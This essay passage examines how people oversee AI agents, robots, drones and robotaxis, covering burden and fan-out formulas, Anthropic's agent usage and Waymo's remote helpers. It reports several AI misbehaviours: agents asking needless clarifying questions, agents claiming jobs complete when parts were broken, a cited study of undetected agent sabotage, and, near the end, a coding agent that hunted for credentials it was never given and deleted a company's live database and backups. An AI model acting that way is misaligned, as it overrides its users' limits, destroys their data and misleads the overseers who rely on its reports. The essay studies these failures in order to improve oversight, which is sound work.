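Asking too often is also a problem. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) found that four of the five small models they studied asked for clarification on more than 80 percent of requests that were already clear. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft the user means, even though there is only one such draft.

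The researchers measured an overseer's burden as

B = (W + 2I) / N,

where *N* is the number of episodes, *W* the number the overseer watches and *I* the number of interventions. If an overseer watches 100 of 200 episodes and intervenes in 50, the burden is (100 + 100)/200 = 1. If a change to the agent means that the overseer watches 60 and intervenes in 5, the burden falls to 0.35, a reduction of 65 percent.

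To reduce the burden, they read two signals from inside the model, one for whether the request was clear and one for whether the model was about to ask a question. When the request was clear but the model was about to ask anyway, they adjusted its internal activity to make it act instead. In three trials with one of the models, this cut the burden by 73, 91 and 87 percent. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions increased the burden every time, by 1 to 20 percent.

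The method removed few useful questions, but in each trial the agent acted on a few more ambiguous requests without asking (in one trial, 11 instead of 8 out of about 100). The burden formula counts such a mistake the same as an unnecessary question. This is reasonable when the mistake is sending a colleague the wrong draft, but not when it could be deleting a database.

The interventions came from a simulated workspace with three items, where a fixed rule with access to the right answer determined when to intervene. An independent human annotator agreed closely with the rule's output, but no similar check supports the way the simulated overseer divided its attention. Records of people at work would be messier, because people overlook errors and, if Modgil's annotators are typical, disagree about when to step in.

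In 45 to 67 percent of episodes, agents asked again after the user had already answered. This had a much simpler cause than the other needless questions, because the software had not shown the agent its own earlier question. Once it did, the repeated questions stopped completely in the two models the researchers checked.

### How far to leave the choice to the agent

An agent that says it would ask the user may not ask when it is doing the task. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, request missing information or refuse. The models then did the same tasks with simulated tools. All ten asked less often when they had to act. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the share of tasks in which it asked fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause is unclear.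 But a company can't use answers to hypothetical questions to predict how often its agent will check with users.

Agents did much better with explicit rules. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested were right at least 97 percent of the time, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. These were short, simple cases, and a real policy would leave more room for interpretation. Still, the result suggests that people should list in advance the dangerous actions that need permission, and have software enforce the list where possible.

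For everything else, letting agents choose when to ask seems reasonable, as long as a missed question leads only to some rework. Newer models may choose better than the ones in these experiments. There is less reason to trust a separate monitor to pick the moment, because the language models in Modgil's study did little better than chance and those in Teo's interrupted most of the work that was going well.

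The person also needs to be able to reply with more than a yes. In the tool test, Pochampally answered every question with the same approval. The agent then proceeded after 97.5 percent of simple requests for permission, but after only 65 percent of questions that offered an alternative and 33 percent of those about timing. Nearly half of the questions were not simple requests for permission. In a study of 12 people who used *Magentic-UI*, several wanted a third option, besides approving and refusing, that would let them change what the agent was about to do.

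## One person, many machines: drone operators and Anthropic's staff

While one agent works, its user can start another. With several running, two may need help at once, and the user has to remember what each was doing. Researchers studied this problem with robots and drones long before coding agents existed, and they have a formula for how many machines one person can keep working.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

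Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that drives in whatever direction a person chooses until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops. Its neglect time, N, is how long it can work acceptably without human attention. Its interaction time, I, is how long a person must attend to it before it can be left alone again. One full cycle lasts N + I, and the robot takes up I of the person's time in each cycle. A person who does nothing else can therefore look after

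(N + I) / I = N/I + 1

robots. This number is the fan-out. If a robot runs for 8 minutes after 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 5, because the person has time for four others while it runs.

The same calculation works for AI agents. Suppose an agent's turns last 45 seconds, about the median in Claude Code, and the user needs 30 seconds to read each result and write the next message. The fan-out is 45/30 + 1 = 2.5 agents. Suppose instead that turns last 45 minutes and each needs 5 minutes of attention. The fan-out is then 45/5 + 1 = 10. The user spends ten times as long on each message in the second case but can look after four times as many agents.

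These totals include the agent the user is attending to, and a coding agent usually does nothing while its user reads. On average, only 1.5 of the 2.5 agents in the first illustration are working at any moment, and 9 of the 10 in the second. Few people want to spend the whole day supervising agents, either. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats extra robots as just one possible use of the time a robot leaves free. A developer who keeps half the day for other work would have a fan-out of 1.25 in the first illustration and 5 in the second.

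Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested the idea with races. People competed in groups of eight, each using up to 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze, with cash prizes for the fastest. Fan-out, measured as the average number of robots making progress, was 1.46 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 for robots that bounced off obstacles and kept trying, and 5.11 for robots that could plan a route around them. With fewer obstacles in the maze, fan-out for the planning robots reached 9.09.

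Making the robots faster reduced fan-out, the number of robots one person could keep active at once. When the bouncing robots went five times as fast, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 because they got stuck sooner. People couldn't keep even one of the fastest simple robots moving all the time.

Faster AI agents would lower fan-out in the same way unless people gave them larger jobs. If the agents in the second illustration worked twice as fast, their turns would last 22.5 minutes and fan-out would drop from 10 to 5.5. Total output would stay the same because the user, spending 5 minutes on each turn, could still handle only twelve turns an hour. The user would just need fewer agents to stay fully occupied.

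Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed a robot at a random spot, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it got stuck. This overestimated neglect time, partly because users could see a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it early. They switched to timing each robot from one command until it stopped making progress or received another command.

Using the length of an AI agent's turn as its neglect time can also lead to a serious overestimate. An agent that misreads the shop's tax rule ten minutes into a 45-minute turn will carry on for another 35 minutes without appearing to be stuck. If that is typical, its neglect time is ten minutes and the fan-out is 10/5 + 1 = 3. A user who went by turn length would start ten agents but have time to catch the mistakes of only three.

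### Waiting for the operator

The basic formula assumes that a person attends to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time, W, to the interaction time:

fan-out = N / (I + W) + 1.

A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. The operator also needs time to understand the drone's situation again after working on something else. Cummings and Mitchell count this reorientation as part of the interaction time, because their software could record when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its problem. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that reorientation limits fan-out more than anything else does, however capable the robots are.

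In the illustration with 45-minute turns, an average wait of 10 minutes would cut the fan-out from 10 to 45/15 + 1 = 4. But this calculation treats waiting as if it used up the user's attention. Each agent would still need only 5 minutes of attention in an hour-long cycle, so the user could in principle look after twelve, each working 75 percent of the time instead of 90. The figure of four makes sense if waiting is dangerous, as it is for a drone flying over enemy air defences. A coding agent waiting for an answer usually just loses time. A driverless car stopped in traffic and waiting for a remote helper is somewhere in between.

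Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters with 12 people, nine of whom had some experience as pilots. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew their own routes, and the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person used one of four displays, with three people per display:

- a table of times and targets
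- a timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

Each operator did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Interaction took an average of 81.5 seconds and queueing 35 seconds, while delays from problems the operator apparently hadn't noticed took 263.7 seconds. In the harder session, including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest with automatic firing, which did much of the routine work but still left operators to notice when a plan had gone wrong.

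Operators performed badly with the display that made recommendations. They became absorbed in rearranging the schedule to avoid busy periods the computer had predicted, and lost track of drones that already needed help. Accepting a recommendation sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere in the schedule. Late in the harder session, several difficult changes of plan came due at once and the drones had to queue. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had.

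With three people per display, one or two weak performers could explain much of this. The times for unnoticed problems also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 240 seconds. The software recorded a problem as unnoticed if a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, but the operator may have spent some of that time thinking before the first click. In that case, the measured I would be too low and W too high, but the formula uses their sum, which would be unaffected.

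Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. With that limit, one person in the illustrations could handle 1.75 and 7 agents instead of 2.5 and 10.

### One commander and a hundred robots

One person can direct far more machines when a single instruction covers many of them. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a field exercise in November 2021 at a US Army training site built to resemble a town. Two trained commanders took turns directing a swarm of ground robots and drones from a virtual-reality headset. According to Oregon State University's account of the project, they chose a "play" for the swarm, as a quarterback does, instead of driving individual vehicles.

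A commander might order the swarm to survey a building, for example. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby and turned the order into instructions for each one. Drones with low batteries automatically swapped places with fresh ones. An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload from physical measurements and a model of what they had to look at, and classed 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload.

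The fan-out formula still applies with groups in place of individual robots. With 8 minutes of neglect time and 2 minutes of interaction time per group, a commander can manage five groups, or 100 robots if each group has 20. The exercise is good evidence that this can work, but the team that built the system also evaluated it. The exercise also involved only two commanders, who had plans prepared and tested in simulation beforehand.

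A developer can do something similar when the jobs are alike. One instruction to replace an outdated function could direct 20 agents, each working on a different part of the shop's code. But a mistake in the instruction would reach all 20 at once. The method also helps little when agents have different jobs and come back with different questions, as they do for many developers.

### Developers with several agents

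For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three. Everyone's maximum was between three and eight, except for one person who had sent small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. These numbers are closer to the illustration with 45-second turns than to the one with 45-minute turns, but the group was small and the researchers didn't measure neglect or interaction times.

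The interviews suggest that noticing when an agent needs attention is a problem here as well. These developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, so an agent could sit idle until someone happened to look at its window. Reorienting was also difficult. One developer could no longer remember, or find, what they had asked the agent in another window to do.

Sometimes the work itself limited the number of agents. One developer found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of the same code, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another. Olsen and Wood had a similar problem in early tests, when all the robots started in one corner of the maze and most had nowhere useful to go. The fan-out formula assumes there is always a separate job for the next machine.

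Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which jobs can run side by side, logs each agent's work, and shows on one screen which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised about one more agent at their busiest. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool seems to have reduced the time agents spent waiting without making it much easier to judge the agents' work.

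That judgement takes effort even when agents save work overall. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 83 percent thought agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents both thought this and rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Forty-one percent said agents often reported a job complete when parts were missing or broken. Developers who can't trust these reports have to check the work, which adds to the interaction time of every turn.

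*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, 2026) studied how 19 experienced developers organised their supervision and compared the results with discussions on Reddit. Developers coped by focusing on planning, turning guidance they often repeated into reusable instructions, and delegating some supervision to other agents.

Planning raises fan-out only if it lengthens neglect time by a larger factor than it lengthens interaction time. Suppose a developer spends 15 extra minutes on a plan, so that each turn needs 20 minutes of attention instead of 5, and the agent can work for three hours instead of 45 minutes. The fan-out is 180/20 + 1 = 10, the same as before. Olsen and Goodrich made this point about a robot that could run for a long time but would take too long to instruct, because it would need instructions in formal logic. Reusable instructions are more promising. If the same 15 minutes of planning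 served four jobs, each would need less than 9 minutes of attention, and the fan-out would be more than 21.

### Six agent hours for every human hour

The most detailed account of a whole company working this way comes from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The figure excludes agents that run entirely on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report on the study, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation.

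Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Their main evidence is that agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for human input, as Fortune reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Over about a year, the share of interactive sessions in which employees were managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent. The researchers call this "meta-work", which includes writing specifications for groups of agents, reviewing agents' performance and setting one agent to check another's output.

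The fan-out these figures imply depends on whether an agent hour includes waiting. For an employee who works 40 hours a week, a ratio of six to one means 240 agent hours. If all 240 are hours of work and fall within the employee's working day, an average of six agents are busy at once. With 80 percent of session time spent waiting, that would take about 30 open sessions. If the 240 hours include waiting, the agents work for only 48 hours, which is little more than one busy agent per employee.

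The 80 percent may also include nights and weekends. Someone who works 40 hours a week is off for the other 128, so a session left open all week would be idle 76 percent of the time even if its agent never waited during working hours. Anthropic's figure would probably be lower if it counted at most an hour of each wait, as Zhu and colleagues did with the TraceLab records, though waiting might still make up more than half.

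Even during office hours, an agent's waiting time isn't necessarily a loss. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle drone is an expensive aircraft going unused, but an agent waiting for a reply uses little computing power. If an employee has already given agents the most valuable jobs, leaving the agents idle may be better than inventing more work that someone will have to check.

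Sources differ on what the figure for meta-work measures. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, says that employees spend about 22 percent of their time managing agents, while Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the figure as a share of Claude sessions. If these sessions are shorter than others, they could take up much less than 22 percent of an employee's time. But a count of sessions misses any supervision that happens elsewhere, such as reading an agent's work in a shared document.

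Anthropic is also an unusual company, because it makes the agents and its staff are experts in using them. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to "use Claude for everything", so some people may run more agents than they need. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the company's motives for publishing the study shortly before an expected stock-market listing. The finding that people are the bottleneck makes the product look somewhat better, since it implies that the agents could do more if people could keep up. The six-to-one ratio may not apply to other companies, although the TraceLab records and the Microsoft interviews both suggest that agents elsewhere also spend a lot of time waiting for people.

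### Reading everything the agents write

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. They used a reading speed of 250 words a minute and counted each token, the small unit of text that a language model produces, as three-quarters of a word. Hochstein gives the results by department, from which it is easy to work out how much someone could read in a 40-hour week:

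| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share readable in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | all |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | all |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

At 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading covers about 6.4 million words. Someone who read twice as fast would still need more than five 40-hour weeks to read each week of output. No one has 40 free hours a week for reading, and the median Anthropic employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

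A single agent can write faster than a person can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5, less than a sixth as many. If supervision meant reading every word as it appeared, fan-out would be well below one, so the developers who run three agents at a time must be supervising them some other way.

There is no evidence that engineers should read everything an agent writes. Its output can include notes to itself, repeated attempts and code that it later replaces. One developer in the Microsoft interviews read the agents' written summaries and did not look at the code. If the parts that mattered made up 5 percent of the output, an Anthropic engineer could read them in about 21 hours. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written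 code. This is only partly reassuring, because people can only reverse the mistakes they find.

Selective reading works only if people can tell which parts matter. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect a coding agent's sabotage, most often because they barely reviewed the code. An agent's own summary may not help, because an agent that has misunderstood the job will probably describe it wrongly too.

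How much a reader can afford to skip also depends on how many traces a mistake leaves. Suppose an engineer spends the whole week reading a random 9.4 percent of the output (40 hours out of 424). A mistake that shows in only one place has a 9.4 percent chance of being in that sample. If it shows in ten separate places, the chance that the engineer reads at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.094)¹⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

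A wrong tax rule might appear in the plan, the code, the tests and the final summary, so someone who reads only a sample of the output has several chances to catch it. A command that copies passwords to an outside server may appear only once. Reading more of the output is a poor defence against such a command, which will already have run by the time anyone reads the log.

### Which agent to answer first

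When several agents need help, a person has to choose between them, and the agents give little sign of which need is most urgent. An engineer in Anthropic's study compared them to children, one of whom says "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" in the same tone as another who has cut a finger and is bleeding.

If ten agents are waiting, their requests look equally urgent and each takes 5 minutes to answer, the person will on average answer 4.5 others before reaching the one that matters most, a delay of more than 22 minutes. With a reliable signal of urgency, the person could answer that one straight away.

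Hochstein relates the problem to a well-known paper by Gary Klein and colleagues on what automation would need to be a good "team player". One requirement is a model of what the people it works with are doing and trying to achieve. An agent that doesn't know its user is fixing a broken payment page can't tell whether its question about a button colour should wait. The problem was easier for Horvitz's LookOut because no other agents were competing for its user's attention.

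Olsen and Goodrich discuss three ways to choose the next robot, each with a drawback. Software can go through the robots in turn, which takes no effort from the person but may leave the one in trouble until last. The person can look over all of them and pick, which takes longer with every robot added. Or software can rank them by need, which works only as well as the measure of need. Their example is a security system that shows a guard whichever camera has detected the most movement, so in a windstorm it will mostly show trees.

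Some of Anthropic's staff have tried the ranking method, using an agent to sort requests from other agents. It could probably tell urgent requests from trivial ones when they describe the situation correctly. It would have more trouble if an agent had mistaken the live database for the test one, because that agent's request would sound routine. A rule that puts irreversible actions first wouldn't depend on how the request is worded, though something would still have to recognise the action as irreversible.

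Any such ranking covers only the agents that have stopped to ask, and most of those can wait without doing damage. An agent that is confidently working on the wrong thing doesn't appear in the queue, and its user is less likely to check on it while nine others are asking for attention.

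## Remote helpers for driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 3,000 driverless taxis. When a taxi can't interpret something it encounters, it can send a question to a shared pool of remote helpers. It may be standing in the middle of a junction while it waits for an answer.

### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual layout of cones. The car might ask a helper which lane the cones close. The helper sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The helper may reply with a fact about the road, a request to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, a suggested path. The car's software drives throughout, and can delay or decline the helper's suggestions. In one of Waymo's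 examples, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

Helpers don't watch the cars between questions. Waymo wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that a helper who has answered one car returns to the pool and takes the next request from any car. The helper therefore never has to notice that a car is in trouble, which took Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators the most time, but does have to make sense of an unfamiliar scene with each request. The answer reaches the car in "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo says the car has usually resolved the question itself by then.

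Driving a car remotely is much more sensitive to delay, because the person steers and brakes over the network. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A remote driver abroad would see the road a quarter of a second late, and each turn of the wheel would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. At 120 kilometres per hour, the car would travel about 17 metres in that half second, plus the distance it covered while the driver reacted.

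Waymo told a senator that it has never used remote drivers. It has built a tool that lets a helper move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 staff had used it only in training. Tesla told the same senator that its helpers can drive a car as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels about 2 metres during a half-second delay.

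*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on replies from seven companies, criticises Waymo for using helpers overseas, partly because of the longer delay. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit on delay for remote advice. An extra tenth of a second each way probably matters little when the whole exchange takes several seconds.

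The risk of bad advice, which the report also raises, is more serious. All the companies said their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a helper and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. A car can reject advice that conflicts with something it has clearly detected, such as a cyclist in its path, but it has little basis for checking advice about a scene it needed help to interpret.

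### How many cars each helper serves

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 helpers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The 70 include a US-based team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 are available for ordinary questions. About half of the helpers work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines.

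However, many of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any time. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles each hour across the fleet. If a moving car averages 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 for each helper.

Neither ratio shows how often the cars request help. If each answer takes 30 seconds of a helper's time, the fan-out formula implies that 23 cars would keep one helper fully occupied if each requested help roughly every 11 minutes. If each did so every two hours, the helper would be busy about a tenth of the time. Waymo's published staffing is consistent with either rate.

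All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their helpers intervene. Waymo treats its figures as a trade secret, though it says that requests per mile have fallen. It also argues that the number of requests is not very informative, because cars resolve most of them without a helper's answer. Companies could meet that objection by publishing how many answers changed what a car did.

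### Cars that hand control to the driver

Other automated cars rely on the person inside. With partial automation, the driver has to watch the road all the time. With more advanced systems, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies of how long people take to start steering or braking after a request or a sudden hazard. The studies had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 average times, each for one group of people under one set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 33 metres every second:

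| | Take-over time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest average | 0.69 s | 23 m |
| Mean of all averages | 2.72 s | 91 m |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 4.17 s | 139 m |
| Longest average | 19.79 s | 660 m |

The car covers these distances before the driver has done anything, so stopping would take considerably further.

The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. Drivers generally responded more slowly when they had more time, by an average of 1.35 seconds in experiments that compared a large time budget with a small one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare first check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a slower response isn't necessarily worse.

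Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds, or about 44 metres at this speed. Drivers also took over about a second faster the second time. Many experiments repeat the event several times, so their averages may underestimate the time needed by someone who has to take over once in six months.

For safety, the slowest drivers matter more than the average one. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds is for average times, so it understates how much individual people differ. Some averages also exclude people who never responded, and nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers were in no physical danger. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to say how much warning is safe, but they cite an earlier review of eleven studies, which judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car must recognise a problem 233 metres ahead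 to give 7 seconds of warning.

### Stopping to wait for an answer

A car that can stop safely by itself doesn't need a helper to respond within 7 seconds. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says that if no helper responds, the truck will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Markey that its helpers don't have to respond in real time to prevent a collision.

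A safe stop affects the timing condition by lengthening the time to harm. The distracted driver has a few seconds to look up, understand the road and act. The remote helper of a car parked on the shoulder can take several minutes over the same decision, or pass it to someone with more training. Both decisions may need the same amount of information from a person, but it is far easier to supply when it isn't urgent.

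Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can reach a safe place without guidance. The car has to detect early enough that it is in trouble and have somewhere to stop. A helper's answer could still be urgent if the car gets stuck in a traffic lane.

A coding agent can usually stop more easily than a car can, by not taking its next action. But if it stops halfway through moving the online shop's orders to a new database, the shop may be unable to take payments until someone answers. Whoever sets up the job has to decide beforehand where the agent can safely pause.

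### When hundreds of cars needed help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a helper to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days. A car that asked waited for confirmation, so the check worked as an approval gate.

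Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. At around 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at junctions without working lights, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

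Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest required someone to retrieve the car. The filing shows that more than 1,500 is the number of stops, or almost two per car, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports it as the number of robotaxis that stalled. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

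Although a stationary car can't hit anyone, the stops still did harm by holding up emergency crews. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

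A single car can cause this problem. In March 2026, a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer eventually got into the taxi and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

A shared pool of helpers works well when cars run into trouble at different times. Suppose the helpers can answer 60 questions a minute and normally receive 40, so most cars get an answer within seconds. If a blackout doubles the questions to 80 a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After 20 minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait almost 7 minutes. Average staffing figures are a poor measure of this risk because they don't show how many cars might need help at once.

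Answering cars in the order they asked is also not always best. Photographs of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if helpers treat each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's remedies partly support this view, as they include an alert that warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. On the day of the blackout, Waymo took almost an hour from the start of the surge to suspend service.

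Waymo can now also mark a whole district as having no power, so cars there send fewer requests for help. This is probably more effective than hiring more people, because hundreds of separate answers during a blackout mostly repeat one fact, and a single message to every car can replace them. The swarm commanders reduced their work in the same way, by giving one order to a group.

At a hearing in March 2026, city officials also asked Waymo to connect its software to the city's notices of areas to avoid, so that its cars would stay away from emergencies. Waymo's representative wouldn't commit to this at the hearing, and couldn't say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. A state law also required robotaxi companies to have, by July 2026, a phone line on which emergency crews could reach a person within 30 seconds. That shortens the wait for a firefighter who needs a car moved,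 but San Francisco's fire department said that remote helpers sometimes couldn't move the cars.

### The California freeway restriction

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures.

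Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. It also paused freeway driving elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo's cars had been using freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the company's second halt to freeway rides that year.

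The reasons Paoletto reports from the department don't mention remote helpers, so it is unclear whether helpers played any part. The cars may have asked for help and received bad advice, asked but gone ahead before an answer arrived, or never asked at all. Bad advice would suggest a problem with the helpers' training or with what they could see. If the cars never asked, more helpers or faster connections would have made no difference, because the cars had to recognise the closure as a problem before they could ask about it. Until someone publishes a record of the requests, the incidents aren't good evidence for or against remote assistance.

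They also have to be weighed against Waymo's overall record. The company told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. KQED reports that Waymo puts the reduction at 88 percent in San Francisco. Waymo produced both comparisons and has an interest in the result, but it doesn't ask regulators to keep its crash descriptions confidential, so some outside checking is possible.

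If the figures are roughly right, cars that mostly drive themselves and occasionally ask for advice can be much safer than human drivers. But the figures don't show how much of that safety comes from the helpers and how much from the driving software. They also count only crashes, so they leave out the 40 minutes an ambulance spent behind a stopped taxi.

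## AI agents that did damage before anyone could stop them

Drivers notice immediately when a robotaxi stops in the road, but a software agent can delete a company's records while nobody is looking, or keep deleting them while its user tries to stop it. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 failed the timing condition in different ways. In one, the agent acted too fast for anyone to react. In another, the user's commands to stop had no effect. In the third, nobody was watching.

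### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them.

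The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent searched local files for another way in, found an access token with broad powers, and used it to delete a storage volume. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were lost too because they were on the same volume as the live data.

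Some of these details come from a "confession" the agent wrote when Crane asked it to explain itself, and The Verge advises treating them with caution in its article *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*. Railway's later report that it recovered the data is separate evidence that the deletion happened.

Pressing stop in Cursor would probably not have cancelled the request once Railway had received it, even within the eight seconds that the shop developer in the first section needed to stop a deletion. Someone watching would have had to react earlier, when the agent started looking for login details that nobody had given it.

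An approval gate would have removed the time pressure, but it might not have saved the database. By its own account, the agent guessed what it was deleting and didn't check, so a permission prompt might have shown a request to delete a storage volume without indicating that it held live data. Most testers in Anthropic's trial approved commands that were much more obviously dangerous.

A token that worked only in the test environment would have blocked the deletion without anyone having to read a prompt. PocketOS hadn't realised how much the actual token allowed. Railway has since added a delay before deletions take effect. If the delay were 24 hours, the harm would take 9,600 times as long as the original nine seconds, and a company whose reservations vanish on a Friday afternoon would surely notice within a day.

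PocketOS eventually got its data back, but until then it had to rebuild what it could by hand. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. A recent backup stored with another company would probably have shortened it. The nine-second deletion did so much damage mainly because PocketOS had no quick way to undo it.

### Trying to stop OpenClaw from a phone

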